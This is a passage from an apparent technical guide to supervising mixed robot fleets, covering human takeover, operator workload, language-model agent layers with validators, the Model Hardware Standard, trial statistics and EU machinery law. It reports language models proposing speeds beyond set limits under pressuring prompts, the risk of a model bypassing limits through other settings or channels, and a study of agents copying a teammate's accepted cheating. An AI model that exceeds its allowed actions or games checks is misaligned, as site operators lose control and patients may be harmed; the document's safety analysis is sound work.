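INTERVENED is best for a short rescue. If an arm is stuck against a shelf, a person can free it with the robot's controls and switch back to AUTOMATIC, and the robot then continues its order. If the software detects that the order cannot continue, the robot changes to MANUAL and clears the order. A learned policy may have an advantage after a rescue because it can start again from whatever its cameras show, while a scripted controller may have no rule for the position in which the person left the arm.

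The handover can create a traffic problem. When a robot enters INTERVENED mode, it removes all its zone requests from its state message, even if it is inside a RELEASE zone. As with a revoked permission, fleet control could wrongly treat this as the robot leaving the zone, so it has to check the robot's operating mode and position before it lets another robot in. Staff can make this easier by driving the robot out of the zone before they switch it back to AUTOMATIC.

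Remote takeover needs more than VDA 5050. The standard has no predefined command that puts a robot into INTERVENED mode, and no messages for camera images or steering. Each maker has to supply its own connection and controls, so a remote operator with robots from five makers may need to learn five control systems. Those connections also have to keep working when a robot needs help, which may be when the network is at its worst.

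The operator may not have much time either. In simulated tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the progress probe first raised an alarm 60% of the way through a failed run, on average. For a 30-second pick, that would leave 12 seconds to notice the alarm, open the camera view, work out what is wrong and take control. A person looking after several robots will often be too late, so the robot needs a safe way to wait.

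### One person and many robots

VDA does not limit how many robots one person may supervise, but a site can make a rough estimate. The packing robot in the first section worked a shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that percentage measures time, each robot needs a person for 3.6% of the shift. About 28 such robots would fully occupy one person, but queues would become a problem with far fewer. If robots need help independently of one another, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time in a group of 10, and 16% of the time in a group of 20.

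These estimates are probably optimistic. They leave out the time an operator needs to switch between robots and work out what has happened. Failures also come in groups, because a network fault or a new kind of packaging can affect every robot at once.

False alarms add more work. In the earlier example, each robot raised about 16 alarms a shift. Ten robots would raise about 160 in eight hours, or one every three minutes, and 60% would be false. An operator might reasonably start to dismiss them without looking. The site could raise the alarm threshold for cheap items and keep it low for blood samples, so the operator gets fewer alarms and a larger share of them matter.

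None of this is a measured workload limit. A site can measure its own limit by starting with a few robots per person and recording when each alarm arrives, when the person responds and when the robot resumes work. If robots wait longer for help as the fleet grows, the site needs another operator or fewer alarms before it adds more robots.

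## Letting a foundation model choose the robot's actions

The failure detectors in the previous section raise an alarm after the robot has started moving. An agent layer allows an earlier check, because the language model has to name a function before the robot does anything. Software called a validator compares each proposed action with fixed limits and can refuse it.

### From a request to a function call

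Suppose a nurse tells a linen robot to take a cart to ward 4. The language model receives the request, the limits that apply, and a list of functions such as "drive to a named place" or "read the laser scanner". It replies with a function call, which is the name of a function and its input values, such as a destination. If the validator allows the call, the robot carries it out and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next call. If the validator blocks it, the model gets the reason and can try something else.

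*ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a contract with four parts, *C* = ⟨*A*, *O*, *V*, *L*⟩. The paper's software connects language models to robots that run ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System.

- ***A*** is the list of functions and the values each one accepts.
- ***O*** is a program that puts the robot's sensor data into the same format for every model.
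- ***V*** is the validator.
- ***L*** is the log.

At step *t*, the model receives an observation *oₜ* and proposes a call *uₜ*. The validator then computes a decision *dₜ*, either ALLOW or BLOCK, and a reason *rₜ*:

(*dₜ*, *rₜ*) = *V*(*uₜ*; *P*, *M*)

Here *P* is the site's safety policy and *M* describes what the robot can do. The log entry for each step contains the time, the observation, the proposed call, the decision, the reason and the outcome.

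If the speed limit is 1.0 metre per second and the model generates a call to drive at 1.3, the validator blocks the call and returns the limit as the reason. The model might then generate a call to drive at 0.8, which the validator allows. The log contains both calls, so a manager can find out how often the model's calls exceeded the limit, even if the robot never did.

The safety policy also contains a list of permitted functions. ROSClaw automatically finds all the robot's functions and passes them to the model, but the model may use only those on the list. Without this list, a model might get around the speed limit by changing one of the robot's settings or sending the command through a different channel.

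The speed limit applies only to direct speed commands. If the model sends a destination to the robot's navigation software instead, the validator checks and logs that request, and the navigation software sets the speed.

The log should also separate what the robot was told to do from what it did. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a test system that records proposed actions, issued commands and observed results separately, because a robot may fail to finish a job even when it can execute the command. After a wrong delivery, those records would help show whether the model chose the wrong shelf or the arm took the wrong box.

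### How much control to hand over

The site or the robot's maker must decide which functions the model can use, and this affects the results as much as the choice of model. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways for language models to control the same robots. When the models directly controlled a simulated arm's movements, the best completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) that moved the arm.

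The supervised VLA still did worse than the same VLA working alone, although the best supervisors nearly closed the gap. But the strongest models helped on tasks that the VLA couldn't do alone. An agent layer is therefore most useful for jobs that combine several skills or need a change of plan, and it may make routine picks slightly worse.

Newer models are better at direct control. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) finds that stronger models succeed more often when they control a robot through the same interface. However, the best model varies between benchmarks, and models are still weak at precise movement near contact. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Phillip Isola of MIT argues that the old objections to language models controlling robots are starting to weaken, though delay and reliability remain problems.

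In the ROSClaw tests, the models took 1.3 to 2.3 seconds on average to choose each call. A factory robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 2 to 3.5 metres in that time. It therefore makes sense to give the model functions such as "drive to the lift lobby" and leave steering to software that reacts faster.

Isola also points out that a robot may not need new hardware to work this way, since a software update can give a cloud-based language model access to the robot's sensors and motors. A site could therefore add an agent layer to a scripted robot that has been in its fleet for years.

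### Four models on the same robot

Cardenas and colleagues used ROSClaw to compare four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They ran the full evaluation on a TurtleBot3 Waffle Pi, a small wheeled robot. Every model received the same instructions, the same functions and the same speed limits of 1.0 metre per second for driving and 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second for turning.

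Each model attempted 40 tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,600 runs. Twenty tasks had results that software could check, from driving forward 1 metre to patrolling three points. Ten were vague commands such as "Explore this room." The other ten were safety prompts that pressed the model to go beyond its limits. The researchers counted how many of these prompts led to at least one blocked action.

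| Model | Checkable tasks completed | Safety prompts with a blocked action | Blocked calls per safety prompt | Typical excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.5% | 14% | 0.32 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 9% | 0.18 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0% | 31% | 0.78 | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.8% | 43% | 1.21 | 57% |

The last column is the median for prompts in which a model commanded too high a speed or too fast a turn. Llama 4 proposed forbidden actions on 4.8 times as many prompts as GPT-5.2. Llama 4 was the weakest model overall, but the other three still differed by a factor of 3.4. The difference between Claude and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The validator stopped every forbidden action before it reached the robot.

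Cardenas and colleagues repeated parts of the test on a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a Unitree G1 humanoid. GPT-5.2 again had the lowest rate of forbidden proposals (12% on the Go2 and 14% on the G1), and Llama 4 had the highest (48% and 54%). They attribute the higher rates on these robots to the larger number of functions. That is plausible, but each figure comes from only 50 prompts.

The models also moved the robot differently when given the same vague command, "Shake and bake", an American expression for hurrying up or getting ready to go. Claude turned the robot from side to side and then drove it forward at 0.5 metres per second. GPT-5.2 moved it back and forth four times at 0.3 metres per second without turning. Gemini drove it in a spiral, and Llama 4 drove it straight ahead for one second.

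The percentages are of limited use to a buyer now because newer versions have replaced these models. They also count blocked proposals made in response to prompts designed to cause trouble, so they are not accident rates. The experiment tested an agent layer on small robots, so it doesn't show how VLAs would compare. The finding that models can behave very differently through the same interface will probably last. Cardenas and colleagues estimate that differences between models caused about three times as much variation in the checkable tasks as differences between runs of the same model.

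### When the model repeats a blocked call

Some runs failed because the model kept proposing the same blocked command. These loops accounted for 31% of Llama 4's failures and 4% of Claude's. ROSClaw had no rule for ending them, although the researchers plan to add one. At about 2 seconds per attempt, ten attempts would keep a robot standing still for about 20 seconds, the time another robot needs to cross the narrow hospital corridor in the earlier example.

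*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. At every turn, the model must either request a movement or call a function named "give up". If the software rejects a movement, the robot stays still and the model gets an error message. A site could add a limit of, say, three rejected movements, after which the robot moves to a waiting place under scripted control and reports an error to fleet control.

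Stating the limits in the model's instructions may also help. When Cardenas and colleagues hid the numerical limits from GPT-5.2 but still enforced them, the share of safety prompts with a blocked action rose from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, a similar framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it rose from 14% to 22%. With 100 prompts in each condition, differences of this size could be due to chance, but including the limits takes almost no effort.

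### Identical functions, different behaviour

Two robots with the same hardware, functions and limits can behave differently because they use different language models. Their VDA 5050 factsheets could still be identical apart from the serial number, so a fleet manager comparing them would reasonably expect the robots to be interchangeable.

Suppose both robots have a function that sets their speed directly, and a nurse tells each one to "make some room" in a corridor 1.8 metres wide. One robot's model drives it half a metre forward, close to the wall. The other robot's model turns it in a wide arc across the corridor. The validator allows both movements because neither breaks a speed limit, but only the first leaves space for a bed.

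Switching models in ROSClaw took less than two minutes and required changing one setting. An operator could therefore change how a robot behaves without changing any of its declared functions. A new version of the same model can also change the robot's behaviour. Berman and colleagues found that, on a four-legged robot, Claude Opus 4.7 was 24 percentage points better than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but scored 3% at finding a way around invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. The average over all 11 tasks hardly changed, so a manager who looked only at that would have missed both differences.

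The best way to reduce this variation is to give the model narrow functions. If the only functions available are "wait at point 7" and "wait at point 8", two models may choose different points, but the same scripted navigator will drive the robot to either one. Fleet control can also keep both points clear in advance. A catch-all function such as the earlier "performTask" brings the variation back.

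### What a validator can check

A validator is reliable when the answer is in the proposed call or in data that the site already has.

| Question | Can the validator check it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speed within the limit? | Yes | The requested speed |
| May the model use this function? | Yes | A list of permitted functions |
| May the robot go to this place? | Yes | A list of places, or a map of forbidden areas |
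| Is it the place the person asked for? | Sometimes | The original request, with the place clearly named |
| Has someone loaded the cart? | Sometimes | A working sensor or a person's confirmation |
| Is this the right box? | No | A separate check of the box, such as a barcode scan |

ROSClaw's tests used only speed limits and the list of permitted functions, with an optional rule against driving forward when an obstacle was within 0.35 metres. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, describe a stricter validator for teams of different robots. Before each step, it checks that:

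1. the chosen robot has the function;
2. the values are valid and match the person's request;
3. the step comes next in the agreed sequence;
4. the robot is in the right state, such as loaded before it leaves;
5. any information the step depends on has arrived.

In the second check, Liu and colleagues' validator refuses to substitute a different place for the one the person named. Suppose a nurse asks for a delivery to ward 4B, but the site's list contains only wards 4 and 5. A model might choose ward 4 because that makes the plan valid. A validator that checked only whether ward 4 exists would accept the plan.

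They tested the system with a simulated drone and ground vehicle, and with a real humanoid that loaded objects onto a four-legged robot. Giving the language model detailed information about functions, places and rules improved its plans a good deal, but more than 20% of the steps sent to the robots were still invalid, so describing the rules to the model was not enough. With the validator on, the rate was 0%, as expected, because the validator refuses any step that breaks its rules.

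None of this prevents the sample-box mistake from the previous section. After the validator approves a correct "pick" call, an arm running a learned policy can still take the box beside the right one.

### Learned functions beneath the validator

A function that runs a learned policy creates a further problem, because the validator can approve the words "pick up the blue crate" but can't determine what movement the policy will produce from them. A developer replying to Julio, in *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, reported that harmless-looking changes to the wording of an instruction moved a policy outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 paired tests. A check for dangerous words would miss this. The site also needs software that checks the arm's movement, and a separate safety function below that.

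Julio's software has roughly this structure. One layer checks the values in each proposed action, another responds only to live sensor data, and the device's existing safety function works underneath. Julio has tried it on a mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner. This is a good test of whether it can connect to different devices, but weak evidence that it would work in a factory.

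Validators can also block harmless actions. The developer who replied to Julio found that a safety rule in their testing tool triggered in about 4% of harmless runs. At that rate, a robot that does 200 jobs a shift would stop unnecessarily about eight times per shift. A rule that estimates whether a movement looks dangerous can cause this kind of error, but a fixed speed limit doesn't. Buyers should ask for both the false-block rate and the share of dangerous actions caught.

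### Checking the whole plan

Checking one call at a time can leave a robot stranded. Suppose a model plans to collect a linen cart, drive to the lift, ride to the third floor, and go through a corridor that is closed to robots. The validator accepts every call except the last, so the robot stops in the third-floor lift lobby with a full cart, where it may be in the way of patients.

A developer makes this argument in *Where does an intent-validation layer sit relative to Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard*, a forum discussion about a robot-command language called URML. URML software checks the complete plan before the robot starts, and a site can set stricter limits than the robot's maker does. In the linen example, the software would refuse the plan before the robot moved.

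Checking a plan in advance can't cover everything, because some facts aren't known yet. The lift may break down during the trip, or the destination may depend on what another robot finds. A robot therefore needs both a check of the plan and a check before each step. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combined the two for agents that use software tools. When the system blocked an action, the agent could use the checked plan to find another way to continue. The agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as they did with the best alternative, without breaking any of the specified rules.

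Soteria's results may not fully apply to robots. A software agent can often repeat a failed step without harm, while a robot may already have dropped something. For this reason, Liu and colleagues made their system more cautious. It allows the model one new plan if the original is invalid, but if a physical step fails, it stops the mission and reports the failure.

Both kinds of check also depend on having the right rules. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a rule may be wrong, and that blocking individual unsafe actions may still leave the task as a whole unsafe. For example, a robot could obey every speed and zone limit and still deliver medicine to the wrong ward.

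### The Model Hardware Standard

Each of these systems describes a robot's functions and limits in its own way. The AI company Anthropic wants to replace such separate descriptions with a common one, called the Model Hardware Standard. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that the company developed the standard with HHMI Janelia, a biomedical research campus in Virginia, and opened a research preview on 27 August 2026. The standard works with any company's language model.

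Each device gets a driver, a program that translates between the device and other software. Its two basic commands are "read", which gets a value such as a temperature, and "write", which changes one. The driver also lets agents find the device on a network.

The device's owner can use ordinary language to add facts missing from the software, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust, and which safety limits the system will enforce. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor limiting the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm. Such limits might bring the file under EU machinery law, which the next section covers.

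An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to other software, through a command line, or through program code. Code is useful when the model is too slow to direct every step. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the beam with a camera and repeated this until it had worked out how to align the laser. It then wrote a fixed script that could align the laser without the model.

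The same method could suit a mixed fleet. A model could work out how a robot should dock at an awkward charger, and an engineer could read and test the resulting script before the robot used it in service. The robot would benefit from the model's solution but still run a scripted controller.

Most of the early examples come from laboratories. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran one kind of drug-dose experiment about three times faster by having an agent control a robot arm and other equipment. Among robot makers, Universal Robots plans to support the standard, and Doosan Robotics is testing it for quality checks and for coordinating several robots. Amazon Web Services is adding it to Strands Robots, its software for connecting agents to robots. Anthropic and its partners report these examples themselves, and none involves a busy fleet of mobile robots.

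Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert supervision. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated errors as software bugs until researchers guided it to recognise that foam in the samples was causing them. The standard doesn't yet work with devices that have no programming interface. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) adds that the announcement gives no details about authentication, permissions for different users, network isolation or audit logs. A hospital would need all of these before connecting an agent to its lifts.

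Access requires an application. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source after the preview, once it has done more safety work with its partners. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have released the standard publicly.

### Devices and traffic

The Model Hardware Standard and the fleet standards overlap in describing machines, but they solve different problems.

| | Model Hardware Standard | VDA 5050 | Open-RMF |
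|---|---|---|---|
| Connects | An agent to devices | Fleet control to robots | Separate fleets, lifts and doors |
| Describes a robot's limits in | A reference file | A factsheet | Settings for each fleet |
| Decides who goes first | Not covered in the announcement | Site's fleet control | Negotiation, locks or central planning |
| Available now | To approved testers | To everyone | To everyone |

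The reference file has one advantage over the factsheet, which relies on fleet control to respect a robot's limits. According to Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, devices in the new standard also declare interlocks and emergency stops, and agents work within all these limits by default. A site should still ask who can change that default.

But neither announcement sets traffic rules between independent fleets. Suppose a hospital's lift has a software driver that two companies' agents are allowed to use. One writes "floor 2" for its linen robot, and a moment later the other writes "floor 5" for its medicine robot. Both commands are within the lift's limits, so somebody still has to write a rule for which robot goes first, or connect both agents to a system such as Open-RMF that already has one.

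The Strands software lets robots find one another and exchange messages, including instructions in ordinary language. In its main example, one agent tells a mobile robot to bring parts and then has a robot arm load them. This works because a single agent is responsible for both robots. It is less clear what should happen when another company's agent sends the mobile robot a different instruction.

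Agents that share messages may also influence one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, in coding tests, 94% of software agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One of the six main models never cheated, and the study did not include robots. The result is a reason to test a fleet's agents together, but not evidence that robots would behave this way.

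### Sending jobs through Open-RMF in plain English

A language model can also act as a dispatcher for the whole fleet. *Nayantra*, an open-source project announced by shashank_br, connects a model to Open-RMF through MCP. A person might type, "Send robot A to delivery point 3 and put robot B on standby." The model turns this into task requests, Open-RMF handles them like any others, and each robot's navigation software drives it.

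Using a model here is fairly safe because Open-RMF's traffic rules still apply. If the model misunderstands the sentence, it will probably produce a correctly formed request for the wrong job. A validator can check that delivery point 3 exists and that this user may send robots there, but not whether the user meant point 4.

The project was at an early stage in May 2026, when the discussion on the Open Robotics forum ended. A test mode without robots worked from start to finish. The connections to real robots and a simulator also worked but were still maturing, and the announcement includes no success rates. An Open-RMF developer welcomed the project and offered its creator a slot at a monthly meeting.

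A hospital that tries this should have the software show how it interpreted the request and wait for the person to confirm, especially for commands that affect many robots. "Put every robot on standby" may be permitted, but it would stop all deliveries. For routine orders, a form with fields for the item and the ward is probably better than a language model because it leaves nothing to misinterpret. The model is more useful for unusual requests that would otherwise require a call to the person who runs the fleet.

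## Testing, approving and updating the fleet

A site has to test separately whether a new robot handles the standard's messages correctly, whether it succeeds at its job often enough, and whether it is safe near people. A delivery robot can follow every VDA 5050 order and still take the wrong box, and a robot that never touches anyone can still put a lift out of use.

### Testing the messages

The best-known public tests of VDA 5050 are the AGV (automated guided vehicle) Mesh-Ups, where robots from several makers share a floor under one company's fleet control. The machine builders' association VDMA has held them since 2021.

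| Trial | Robot suppliers | Fleet control | What the robots did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dortmund, March 2021 | 6 | KION | Drove in one area with a common layout |
| Dortmund, March 2023 | 9 | KINEXON one day, Siemens the next | Picked up and set down loads, used two storage racks |
| Dortmund, April 2024 | 9 | SYNAOS | Carried goods around a 500-square-metre course |
| Munich, June 2025 | 7 | MHP | Supplied a model production line |

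The 2023 trial is the most informative, because two fleet-control products ran the robots on consecutive days. SAFELOG (2023), one of the robot makers, writes that the teams had two days beforehand for set-up and test drives. In 2025 the organisers did not show a change of control software live, according to VDMA's *Mobile Robots in Production*.

These tests were small. Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* (2024) describes eight robots moving around the 2024 course, while a typical factory fleet has 50 to 200. The participants also had products to promote, and none of their accounts gives the number of failed orders or manual rescues.

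According to VDA, the 2021 test and the first customer projects led to several changes in version 2.0, including simpler rules for accepting orders and corrections to permitted values, characters and field lengths. Field lengths matter because a robot may reject an order number that is longer than its software allows. In KION Group's *AGV Mesh-Up* (2021), a KION manager explains that maps were also a problem because the trucks could not detect a change in the warehouse map and report it to fleet control.

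There seems to be no official VDA 5050 certificate. *OTTO Expands VDA 5050 Support for Mixed Fleet Control* (Futrell, 2026) reports that OTTO's robots are "certified" with software from Idealworks, NAiSE and SYNAOS. That is useful to a site that runs one of those three products, but it is little evidence that the robots will work with a fourth. Testing every pairing of 20 robot models and five fleet-control products separately would take 100 tests.

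A robot can comply with version 3.0 of the standard whatever comes later. BlueBotics, a robot-navigation company that sells a competing approach, argued unconvincingly on its website in April 2026 that no vehicle can be fully compliant because the standard is still changing. It also warned, more usefully, that each new type of vehicle will almost certainly need some custom software, which buyers should budget for.

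A site can do much of the testing itself. VDA publishes schemas, files that let software check whether a message has the right fields, although the official PDF takes precedence if the two differ. A schema can't show whether the robot then does the right thing. For that, an engineer can:

- withhold one order update, send the next, and check that the robot rejects it and stops at its decision point;
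- send the same update twice and check that the robot ignores the second copy;
- disconnect the robot halfway along its base and check that it finishes the released part;
- cancel an order during a pick and compare the robot's report with what is in the tray.

The engineer should run these tests with the learned policy switched on, because a robot whose policy runs in the cloud may fail the disconnection test.

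### Counting successful trials

Suppose a robot completes 300 trial tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A fleet that does 5,000 tasks a day could still fail 50 times a day. To bound the rate at one failure a day, or one in 5,000 tasks, the site would need about 15,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes per trial, that would take one robot 52 days of non-stop work. If the robot failed once, the requirement would rise to about 23,700 trials.

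Few sites will run that many trials for every skill, and they don't need to. A robot that drops a packet of screws back onto the shelf and reports it can try again, but if a robot delivers the wrong blood samples and reports success, a patient may get the wrong treatment. The site should set a strict limit for harmful failures that go unreported and a looser one for failures that the robot reports and can retry, with enough staff to respond when robots call for help.

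The calculation assumes that the trials resemble service, and that assumption is often the weakest part of the evidence. Suppose 10% of real orders involve clear plastic bags, but none of the 15,000 trials did. If the policy fails on one bag in five, the fleet will fail 100 times a day even though every trial succeeded.

The trials also have to be independent. *LEAF* (2026) tested language models that control robots directly, and reran tasks that the models had failed. Two runs of the same task had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs for Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 for Sonnet 5.5. This is good for reproducibility, but it means that repeating an identical trial adds little information. If 30 shelf arrangements are each tested ten times, and the correlation within each arrangement is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to only about 55 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1% to roughly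 5%. It is better to test 300 different arrangements once each.

### What published success rates can show

Robot researchers often report success rates from 10 to 30 runs. With ten runs and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), which recommends at least 100 runs per task. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the same minimum for real robots.

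Small tests can still reveal large differences. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) compares four policies on tasks such as fitting a gear, with 30 runs each. On the gear task, the best policy succeeded 25 times (95% interval 66% to 93%) and the next best 11 times (22% to 55%), so the first is almost certainly better at it. But 30 runs are too few to tell whether it succeeds 70% or 90% of the time, and a warehouse would need very different staffing for those two rates.

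Smaller differences need far more trials. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The same kind of calculation gives the fourth row of this table.

| What the site wants to establish | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| A success rate to within about 30 points | 10 |
| A success rate to within about 10 points | 100 |
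| That one policy succeeds 70% of the time and another 60% | 356 for each policy |
| That one policy fails 1% of the time and another 2% | About 2,300 for each policy |
| That a policy fails less than 1% of the time | 300, with no failure |
| That a policy fails less than once in 5,000 tasks | 15,000, with no failure |

Sequential tests can reduce the work by letting engineers check results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. *Physical AI* cites one that needed up to 32% fewer trials with the same reliability. Engineers have to use a test designed for repeated checks, because checking an ordinary one every day and stopping at the first good result exaggerates the evidence. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to partial success, so a robot that lifts a box and then drops it can get a different score from one that never finds it.

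Simulation is of limited help in testing. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. The idea is to run some situations both in simulation and on real robots, then use the differences to correct the simulated results. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, one such method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the simulation predicts real outcomes well, and none when it doesn't. That is a modest saving for a site that first has to build an accurate model of its own shelves.

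Even very large tests can omit numbers a buyer needs. According to the same survey, RoboArena, which compared policies over thousands of runs at seven institutions, reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy. A buyer should ask for both, along with a list of the test conditions.

### What to repeat after retraining

Retraining can change a policy's behaviour on every task, including those the developers weren't trying to improve, so the old trials are weak evidence about the new version. But the site doesn't have to repeat every trial, because much of the robot's software stays the same. A reasonable division might look like this.

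| Change | Message tests | Task tests | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy for the arm | Cancelling and reporting a pick | All picking tests | Reach, speed and load |
| New policy for driving | Paths, zones and lost connections | All driving tests | Stopping near people |
| New language model in the agent layer | Reports to fleet control | All tests of job sequences | Limits enforced by the validator |
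| New message software | All | A sample | Confirm that safety software is unchanged |
| Higher top speed | Factsheet and speed-limit zones | A sample | All |

The site can learn more from its task tests by running the old and new policies on the same arrangements. Suppose that, out of 300 arrangements, the new policy succeeds on 12 where the old one failed but fails on 4 where the old one succeeded. If the policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. The four new failures are still worth examining. If all of them involve sample boxes, a hospital should refuse the update even though the overall success rate has improved.

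A site should also keep a set of test arrangements that the policy's developer has never seen. Otherwise the developer could train the policy on them, deliberately or not, and the results would show how well the policy had memorized the test.

### Safety standards for trucks and arms

ISO 3691-4 is the main safety standard for driverless industrial trucks. It covers braking, speed, stability and the detection of people, and requires tests of the truck and the place where it works. A site has to mark and restrict areas where a person would have too little room beside a passing truck. The standard does not apply to areas open to people who are unaware of the hazards, so a hospital can't rely on it alone for a corridor with visitors.

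The standard's requirement for detecting people is much stricter than a task trial. It requires "performance level d", meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Proving that with 95% confidence by testing alone would require 100 robots to run day and night for more than three years without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead certify the scanner, safety computer and brakes by analysing their parts, backup channels and ability to detect their own faults, but nobody has a comparable method for a large neural network.

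ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms. Its 2025 revision has one part for the robot and another for the complete application, including the gripper and the workspace. The revision also incorporates guidance on people working beside robots, which used to be in a separate document, and adds cybersecurity requirements.

A delivery robot with an arm has to meet both standards, and someone also has to assess the base and arm together. The base may have a certified scanner that monitors the floor around it, and the arm may have been assessed as safe on a fixed table. But if the arm reaches over the aisle while the base is moving, the separate assessments don't cover the risk of it hitting someone.

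### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the EU must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive. Makers can still assess compliance themselves for most machines, but six categories need an independent assessor, called a notified body.

Two of the six categories that need outside assessment concern machine learning. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists the first as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The second covers machines with such a system built in, but only the learned safety system needs outside assessment.

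| Part of the robot | Does it need outside assessment as a learned safety function? |
|---|---|
| Laser scanner with fixed stopping distances | No, because it does not learn |
| Camera system that learned to recognise people and stops the robot | Yes, if its behaviour counts as "self-evolving" |
| VLA that steers the robot, with a separate certified scanner | No, as long as nobody relies on the VLA for safety |
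| VLA that keeps its arm away from people, with no other protection | Yes, on the same condition as the camera system |

The condition matters because many networks learn during development and stay fixed in service. Cristal Standards (2025) interprets "self-evolving" as covering behaviour learned in training, whether or not the system keeps learning later. A maker could argue that the term covers only systems that keep learning in service, but should get a notified body's opinion before selling the robot.

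The Regulation also affects learned control that has no safety function, by requiring a self-evolving control system to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. This is easy to apply to a robot that picks boxes from one row of shelves, but much harder for the "performTask" robot described earlier, because its maker would first have to define the task.

Writing about Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, The Next Web argues that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes the file may have written a regulated safety component. That is possible if nothing else protects people from the arm. But fixed limits don't learn, so they shouldn't need outside assessment under the machine-learning categories.

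According to CEMA, the European association for farm machinery, autonomous mobile machines must also be able to send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart them.

A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the rules on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that makers would otherwise have had to apply the technical requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act to the same safety system. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will now become part of the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Council of the EU (2026) lists the parts of the AI Act that they must reflect, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until then, makers can use standards written for the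 AI Act to show that they comply.

The start date of January 2027 did not change. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked to postpone two requirements until 11 December 2027, partly because a supporting standard was late. One concerns protection against corruption of the control system, and the other is a log of the safety software versions installed after sale.

For years, a fleet may contain some robots approved under the old directive and others approved under the new law. IBF Solutions notes that dealers can continue to supply machines that makers placed on the market under the directive before the new law's start date. Two robots of the same model could therefore have different paperwork.

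### A certified stop beneath a learned policy

Most makers can avoid certifying a learned policy by putting a certified safety function beneath it, usually the laser scanner and safety computer described in the first section. The policy can't change the scanner's settings or override a stop, so the robot would still brake if the policy were badly trained or received the wrong instruction.

This also lets the maker replace the policy without repeating the whole safety assessment, provided that the new version stays within the assessment's assumptions, which include the robot's top speed, heaviest load and outline. If the new policy makes the robot carry boxes in front of its scanner, the scanner still works but can no longer detect people behind the boxes.

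The design protects against a narrow set of harms.

| What goes wrong | Would a floor-level scanner prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The robot drives towards a person | Usually, within the area and height that it monitors |
| The arm swings at head height | No, unless the arm has its own protection |
| The gripper drops a heavy box on someone's foot | No |
| The robot delivers another patient's medicine | No |
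| The robot parks in front of a fire exit | No |
| The robot stops every time somebody walks past | No, the scanner causes the stops |

Arms are the hardest of these to make safe without making them useless, since they often have to work close to people. At a trade fair in June 2025, the Fraunhofer research organisation presented safety technology for close work between people and machines. Its *automatica 2025* says the technology can ensure safety even when AI generates the robot's movements. If that works in ordinary use, it would extend protection to handling as well as driving, though it still wouldn't identify the right medicine.

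A site can use safety stops to compare versions of a policy. If one version causes 2 scanner stops per 100 trips and the next causes 9 on the same routes, the robots are getting too close to people more often, even if nobody was hurt. Some of the increase may come from a busier corridor, so the site should compare the two versions at the same hours.

### One fault in every robot

Robots that run the same policy can all fail at once. Suppose a hospital changes its floor polish, and reflections from the new surface make the policy classify open doorways as blocked. If 50 robots run that policy, all 50 may stop outside doorways on the same morning. The new floor might also confuse human porters, but they would not all react the same way.

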